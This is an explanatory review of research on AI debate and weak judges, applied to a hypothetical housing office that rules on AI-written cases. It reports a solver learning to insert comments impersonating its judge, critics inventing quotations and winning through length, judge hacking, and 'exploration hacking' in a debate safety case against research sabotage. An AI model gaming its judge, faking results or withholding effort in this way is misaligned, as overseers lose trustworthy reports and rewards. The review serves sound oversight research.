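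The judge could see the whole problem, unlike the judges in experiments with hidden stories. For comparison, Elasky and colleagues ran consultancies in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. They scored judges out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

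| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the bottom two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims rather than test them. Because the two conditions held or failed together, these five pairs can't show which matters more, and both may be signs of more capable models. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

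Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of each kind of judge. In one, the task was to build a tree with a given number of points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points can't have a total below 5, because the whole tree counts as 3 and each of the other two points adds at least 1. The proposer's program would accept a total of 3. The judge had approved the program without a critic, but rejected it after working through this example.

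In another problem, the critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied without checking that the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such instruction.

### Weaker judges and extra rounds

AI companies can use a judge's decisions to train models, which gives the models many chances to learn what the judge gets wrong. A model that learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better is reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In another, a critic trained alongside the solver received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

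Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy eventually fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. A solver trained with an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%.

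Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A critic helped this judge too, and letting the solver answer the critic raised the solver's accuracy further, nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge and a critic. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra round. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that removing later speeches made almost no difference in the pairs where the critic helped. An extra round is probably most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone but the debaters can.

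In the weakened judge's debates, the critic invented quotations, and the solver replied with accusations and words in capital letters. The judge nevertheless focused more on the mathematics after hearing the reply.

The critic also gained an unfair advantage when Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of its critiques. It wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

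### What carries over to people

Suttle and Lillis have no comparable figures for human judges. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) worries that a highly persuadable AI judge would favour whoever could afford the best advocate, but acknowledges that court judges might be more or less persuadable than the models.

AI judges differ from people in ways that could change the size of the effect. *Judge AI* (2026) repeats an experiment in which US federal judges were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant. The AI models ignored sympathy and decided more like law students. In a related experiment reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), an AI model reached the legally correct result every time, while court judges did so 52% of the time. An advocate who appeals to sympathy might therefore do better before a court judge than before an AI model. According to *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), strong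 AI judges tend to give debate speeches lower scores than people do. In Carro and colleagues' later experiment, debate helped people but did not reliably help AI judges.

Reversing the speaking order and presenting only one side would also expose a person who is guessing, because these tests don't depend on how AI models work.

It is reasonable to hypothesize that people, like the AI judges, benefit from a critic only if they check its claims. Chorn and Kovera's mock jurors weren't helped by an expert's admission of a flaw either, but they may not have understood why the flaw mattered, whereas the AI judge that ignored the zero misread a short program. Telling people to check would help only with misreadings like that one.

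Researchers could measure court judges' persuadability directly by giving them Suttle and Lillis's cases and assigning the advocates to sides at random. About 200 decisions would probably be enough to detect an advocate who wins 60% of the time. Collecting that many is realistic, since Guthrie and colleagues recruited 167 magistrate judges for their experiments on judicial bias.

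## Designing procedures for people who rule on AI-written cases

Suppose a city's housing office decides disputes between tenants and landlords, and AI models write the cases for both sides. The office can control things a court usually can't, such as who argues each side, how many drafts each advocate writes and whether a second official hears the dispute with the advocates' sides swapped. Researchers have tested some of these choices on AI-written cases, but others come from courts, committees and laboratory studies in which people wrote the arguments.

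| Step | Where researchers tested it | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the advocates | AI-written cases | Fairly good for matched debate; indirect for the harm of a mismatch | Parties can't choose their own advocate |
| Swap the advocates' sides | AI-written cases, with AI judges | Good for detecting influence, not for correcting it | A second hearing |
| Vary the order | AI-written cases and laboratory studies | Clear order effects, in both directions | Very little |
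| Verify the evidence | AI-written cases | Good | Software and access to documents |
| Let the judge ask questions | AI-written cases | Weak | The judge's time |
| Use a decision form | Mostly laboratory studies and intelligence analysis | Weak, apart from one useful question | A few minutes for each case |
| Record votes before discussion | AI-written cases and committees | Moderate | Several judges for each case |
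| Choose diverse judges | Mostly AI judges and committees | Weak | Recruitment |
| Review doubtful cases | AI-written cases, for confidence only | Weak to moderate | Expert time |

### Matching the advocates

The office should have one model write both cases, with the same documents, word limit and number of drafts for each. The experiments in which AI debate helped people used two copies of the same model, so the harm from using two different models is an inference from the theory and from experiments with AI judges.

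If one party used AI and the other wrote its own case, the cases might differ mainly in presentation. *This House Debates AI* (2026) set a language model against human experts in formal debates, each rated by five people. The model won 51.2% of the time. It generally scored higher than the experts on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence and most other matters of substance.

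Two cases can differ in strength even when the same model writes both. In an earlier experiment by Carro and colleagues, models argued more persuasively for the answer they would have chosen themselves. This helps the judge if the model is usually right about such disputes, but it puts the party with the correct case at a disadvantage when the model is wrong.

Before adopting a procedure, the office can test how much an advocate gains from extra effort. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes an easy way to do this. A model writes several drafts and uses the best one, and researchers can set the number of drafts separately for each debater. Choosing from ten drafts raised accuracy by 20% to 40% and, in some cases, showed debaters exploiting the judge's mistakes. If many of the officials' decisions change when one advocate gets ten drafts and the other gets only one, the office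 should strictly control the number of drafts.

Equal word limits stop an advocate from winning through length, but they hurt the side with more to say, as in the ten-item dispute. The office could let either advocate ask for more space and give both the same extra amount. Officials would have more to read, but the stronger side could present its remaining evidence.

### Swapping the advocates' sides

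Some parties will insist on bringing their own advocates. The office can measure how much the choice of advocate affects rulings by hearing a sample of disputes twice, with the advocates switching sides for the second hearing. A different official should decide the second time, because the first would remember the case.

Suppose the office does this for 200 disputes between a strong advocate and a weak one.

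| Result of the two hearings | Disputes | Wins for the strong advocate | Wins for the weak advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same side wins both times | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| The strong advocate wins both times | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| The weak advocate wins both times | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **200** | **250** | **150** |

The strong advocate wins 250 of the 400 hearings, or 62.5%, so persuadability is (250 − 150)/(2 × 400), or 0.125. The winning side changes in 70 of the 200 disputes, or 35%. A tenant would care more about this percentage than about the persuadability score, which sounds modest.

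Some of the 70 changes probably occurred because two officials can disagree about identical arguments. Such disagreements should favour the strong and weak advocates about equally often. The weak advocate won both hearings in 10 disputes, so roughly 10 of the strong advocate's 60 double wins may also be due to disagreement between officials. That leaves about 50 disputes, a quarter of the total, in which the stronger advocate made the difference. To check this estimate, the office could have two officials decide some disputes without swapping the advocates. If the estimate is right, the officials should disagree about 10% of the time.

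The office needs both figures because either can mislead on its own. If officials tossed coins, the winning side would change in half the disputes, but persuadability would be zero.

With 200 disputes, the true persuadability probably lies between about 0.09 and 0.16. A sample of 50 with the same proportions would give a range of about 0.05 to 0.20, which would still show that the advocate matters.

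The audit also sets an upper limit on the officials' accuracy, just as disagreements between court judges and juries set one on theirs. If each dispute has a single right answer, at least 70 of the 400 rulings are wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 82.5%.

Swapping advocates doesn't show who should have won the 70 disputes, because each side won once. The office should hear them again with matched advocates and a new official. Suttle and Lillis's experiments with AI judges support using swaps to detect an advocate's influence, but they didn't test whether a third hearing produces better rulings.

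### Varying the order

Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in each round, seeing only the earlier rounds. They then made a second version of each debate with the speeches in the opposite order. They avoided turn-taking because in earlier work it had biased an AI judge towards the second speaker.

The housing office can copy this design at almost no cost. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether speaking first or last helps, so the office can't just give the weaker side the better position. Random order is fair across many disputes but doesn't remove the effect of order from any one of them. If several officials decide a case, half should read one side first and half the other, so that the effect roughly cancels out in their votes. Advocates who write at the same time can't answer each other until the next round, so the debate needs at least two rounds.

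### Verified evidence and what courts have learned

People judged AI debates best when a program marked which quotations were real. A New York court had no such check in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), when an airline passenger's lawyers filed arguments citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the decisions, and the court eventually fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

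The opponent caught the error because they had the skill and time to look up the citations. A tenant without a lawyer might have neither. The office should therefore run a program that checks every quotation and citation before an official reads the case, and should give the official the underlying documents. A program can confirm that a decision exists and contains the quoted words, but someone still has to judge whether the decision supports the advocate's point.

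People can know the penalty for invented citations without having learned how to avoid them. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed law students in India and found that 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases to a court could lead to punishment for contempt, but 71.1% had no formal training in using AI ethically. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking AI output, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences may have made these students more careful, but careful students would also find more fabrications.

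Judges who don't accept a false claim may still leave it uncorrected. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) planted errors in lawyers' submissions to eight AI judges, which also had the correct record. The judges adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), although some may have remembered the real case rather than checked the record. They pointed out and corrected the error in 9% of rulings. The correction rate rose to 25% when their instructions stated a duty to confront errors. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 53% to 84%, while two other models' rates didn't change.

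The housing office could require officials to list any false claims they find, even those that didn't affect the result. Otherwise, the advocate can repeat a false claim to another official, who might believe it. The evidence that stating this duty works comes from AI judges, but asking officials to do it takes little effort.

### Questions from the judge

A judge's questions can correct a misunderstanding that the advocates can't see, such as the one that misled the layperson in Irving and Askell's informal trial. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge could speak before the two debaters in every round and decided when to stop. The scoring system deducted 0.05 points for each round, so the judge had a reason to continue only if another round was likely to help.

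That experiment didn't isolate the effect of the questions, so its high accuracy isn't evidence that they helped. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as open problems whether questioning a stronger model helps people judge its answers and which questions work best.

Officials should put each question to both advocates and give them equal space to reply. A private exchange with one advocate would turn that part of the debate into a consultancy. Courts also let the opponent respond. As in cross-examination, though, an answer that exposes a flaw helps only if the judge understands why the flaw matters.

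### Decision forms

A form can make an official answer specific questions before choosing a winner. Liu and colleagues mention checklists, explicit criteria and training among remedies others have proposed for judges' biases. But structured methods often haven't worked as well as hoped. The analysis of competing hypotheses didn't make intelligence analysts more accurate, and asking mock jurors to justify their decisions didn't reduce coherence shifts.

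Warning a judge about persuasive language isn't enough. Kenton and colleagues found that a solver learned to fool the AI judge that saw only its mathematical solution, even though they had told the judge to be objective and "ignore persuasive language". Their instructions also required the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, and warned that the solver might cite results that didn't exist.

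Precise questions may work better than general ones. *Silicon Formalism* examined how court judges and an AI model decided which state's law governed a dispute. The judges made legal errors more often when they applied an open-ended standard than when they applied a definite rule. In one version, the correct law depended partly on whether both parties lived in Nebraska. Of the court judges who wrongly chose Kansas law, 56% argued that the parties didn't both live in Nebraska. A form that asked for each party's home state would make this mistake easier to spot. However, some judges may have deliberately departed from the law to avoid an unfair result, such as a limit on damages, and a rigid form can hide that reason.

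In Brenner and colleagues' experiments with one-sided evidence, asking whether the missing side's arguments would be weaker or stronger removed most of the bias. This is the best-supported question for a form, and the office could adapt it to ask, "What evidence would you expect this side to have if it were right, and could its advocate have obtained it?" Nobody has tested this wording on AI-written cases, but it addresses the difficulty that Hinton's jurors faced.

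The form should be short. It could ask which facts decided the case, what evidence might be missing, which claims were false, and how confident the official is. Officials should fill it in before discussing the case with anyone.

### Separate votes and different judges

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, panels did well by voting, and neither discussion nor weighting votes by confidence added much, so a simple majority is a sensible starting point. The office should record each official's vote and reasons before any discussion. This keeps a lone dissenter's reasons on record and lets the office compare votes before and after to see whether discussion changed the result.

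Separate votes also make agreement easier to interpret. *When consensus acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The rule can make sense if something such as a bribe or a shared prejudice could have swayed all the judges at once.

Suppose seven officials vote on each dispute. In 90% of disputes, each official has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. In the other 10%, a misleading argument persuades all seven to choose the wrong side. When the vote is 6 to 1, the majority is right about 99% of the time. When it is unanimous, the officials are right only 43% of the time, because all seven seldom agree unless a misleading argument has persuaded them.

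The result depends on the invented numbers. If each official were right 95% of the time, a unanimous vote would be right about 86% of the time. The office therefore shouldn't reject every unanimous decision, but it should check some of them as well as split votes.

Choosing officials with different knowledge makes shared mistakes less likely. For a dispute about damp, a panel might include someone who knows building work and someone who knows housing law. Mixed panels of AI judges improved through discussion, but Carro and colleagues didn't test voting by diverse panels. Most of the support for choosing officials this way therefore comes from research on committees.

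A panel of three officials needs three times as many working hours as one official. The office could use panels for evictions and single officials for small claims, then have a panel audit some of the small claims.

### Sending doubtful cases for review

Confident judges were right more often in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but confidence is a crude way to choose cases for review. Suppose the office makes 1,000 rulings with the same pattern of accuracy and accepts only those with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. It would accept 276 rulings, 69 of them wrong, and send the other 724 for review. Those 724 would include 318 of the 387 errors, or 82%, while a random 724 would include about 72%.

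The office might also review disputes with other warning signs, such as a split vote, a result that changed when the advocates exchanged sides, or an advocate's failure to answer a central question. Researchers haven't compared these signs on AI-written cases.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) reports a small test of AI systems that made institutional decisions. One system made two mistakes and flagged both for human review before acting. Two simpler systems made five and six mistakes and flagged none. The result is useful only if the first system didn't also flag most of its correct decisions, since flagging every decision would also catch every mistake.

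The reviewer also needs something the first judge lacked, such as expert knowledge, more documents or the power to order an inspection. Extra time alone didn't help the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study.

UK AISI warns that people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they check is fine. Mixing in some disputes with known answers would keep reviewers alert, measure their accuracy, and show whose confidence is a useful guide to whether they are right.

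### What equal advocates can't fix

Two copies of one model can miss the same evidence. Suppose neither knows about a recent change to the law on deposits. The landlord wins when the copies argue, after they swap sides, and before a panel of seven officials. The result looks stable because none of these checks supplies the missing law. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, may make AI errors more correlated than human ones. The office could have a different model or a human expert search for omissions in some cases, then give the findings to both advocates.

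Some arguments may be too difficult for the judge, even when the advocates present them fairly. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. A longer hearing may help with attention, but an official who can't understand an engineering calculation probably needs an engineer's help. Even prover-estimator debate relies on a person to answer the final question correctly.

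Training a model on officials' decisions can make the officials' mistakes more harmful. If they choose the wrong answer at random 20% of the time, the model still wins more often by giving right answers. But if they almost always believe a landlord who gives exact dates, the model can learn to give exact dates whether or not they are true. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, such training concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

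According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, a problem researchers call judge hacking. Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy.

Even if the housing office refused to let anyone train models on its rulings, landlords who file hundreds of cases could notice which arguments win and tell their advocates to reuse them. The office should therefore repeat its audits, especially after an advocate starts using a new model or suddenly starts winning more often.

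### Asking people to judge less

Human judging is expensive, and some computations are too long for anyone to check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate a judge needs to read. They define a question's debate query complexity as the fewest bits (ones and zeros) a judge can read from the input and the debate and still reach the right answer.

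Suppose Alice claims to have added up a million invoices correctly. She writes down the running total after each one. If the final total is wrong, Bob points to a line that doesn't follow from the line before. The judge can check Bob's claim by adding one invoice to the previous running total. Bob needs only about 20 bits to identify the line, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a computation has s elementary steps, each with two inputs, then

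debate query complexity ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The judge reads about log₂(s) bits to learn which of the s steps Bob disputes, and three more for that step's two inputs and Alice's claimed output. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The paper also proves that if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, so no procedure can do much better. Letting the judge choose at random what to read hardly helps.

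Their main theorem covers essentially every problem that an efficient debate can settle, including some whose full computation would be impossibly long. In each case, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They estimate that the judge needs about 20 bits for an input of a million bits.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so little checking. The number of bits also measures how much the judge reads, not how hard it is to decide. An official can add two numbers in seconds but may need a day to decide whether a landlord acted reasonably.

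Because the judge checks so little, each check also matters more. Suppose a judge gets one elementary step in 1,000 wrong. The chance of an error on a random step is only 0.1%, but a computation with a million steps contains about 1,000 that the judge would get wrong. A dishonest Bob who knows the judge's weaknesses can point to one of them and win, even though Alice made no mistake.

Other researchers count the questions people must answer in a debate rather than the bits they read. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgment as a fixed yes or no answer to each question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) allows the answers to vary and sets realistic limits on the debaters' computing power. In its protocol, one debater estimates the probability of each next step in a computation, the other challenges an estimate, and the judge consults people only about the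 disputed claim.

### Using debate in an argument that an AI system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The case is meant to show that the system won't sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

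In their scenario, the system works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Debate provides the rewards during training and continues to do so while the system is in use. Buhl and colleagues say the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
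2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends heavily on human judges. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that judges' random errors should average out during training, but systematic errors would not. It proposes running trial debates to measure these errors, giving judges better tools, and possibly letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. But a dishonest debater might also block questions that would expose it, so the rules would need some way to distinguish these blocks from legitimate ones.

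The first claim could fail if a debater avoided good arguments during training so that it wouldn't learn to use them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and don't yet know how to rule it out reliably. They also assume that debates can avoid obfuscated arguments.

Before anyone used a finished paper, the company would debate it several times and accept it only if it passed every time. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the debates are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three. But if it passes because every judge shares the same misconception, it will pass all three. Repeated debates also reject more sound papers. If each debate wrongly rejects 10% of them, three independent debates will reject about 27%.

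The argument applies only where a few errors can't do serious damage. In the housing office, it might apply to rulings on small deposits, since a later hearing can return the money. It might not apply to evictions, even if the office's average error rate were low.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment often justify a system after its developers have built it. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides how people manage hazards throughout a system's life. By that standard, the housing office would need to run the side-swap audit before its first real ruling, and again whenever the advocates, officials or types of dispute changed.
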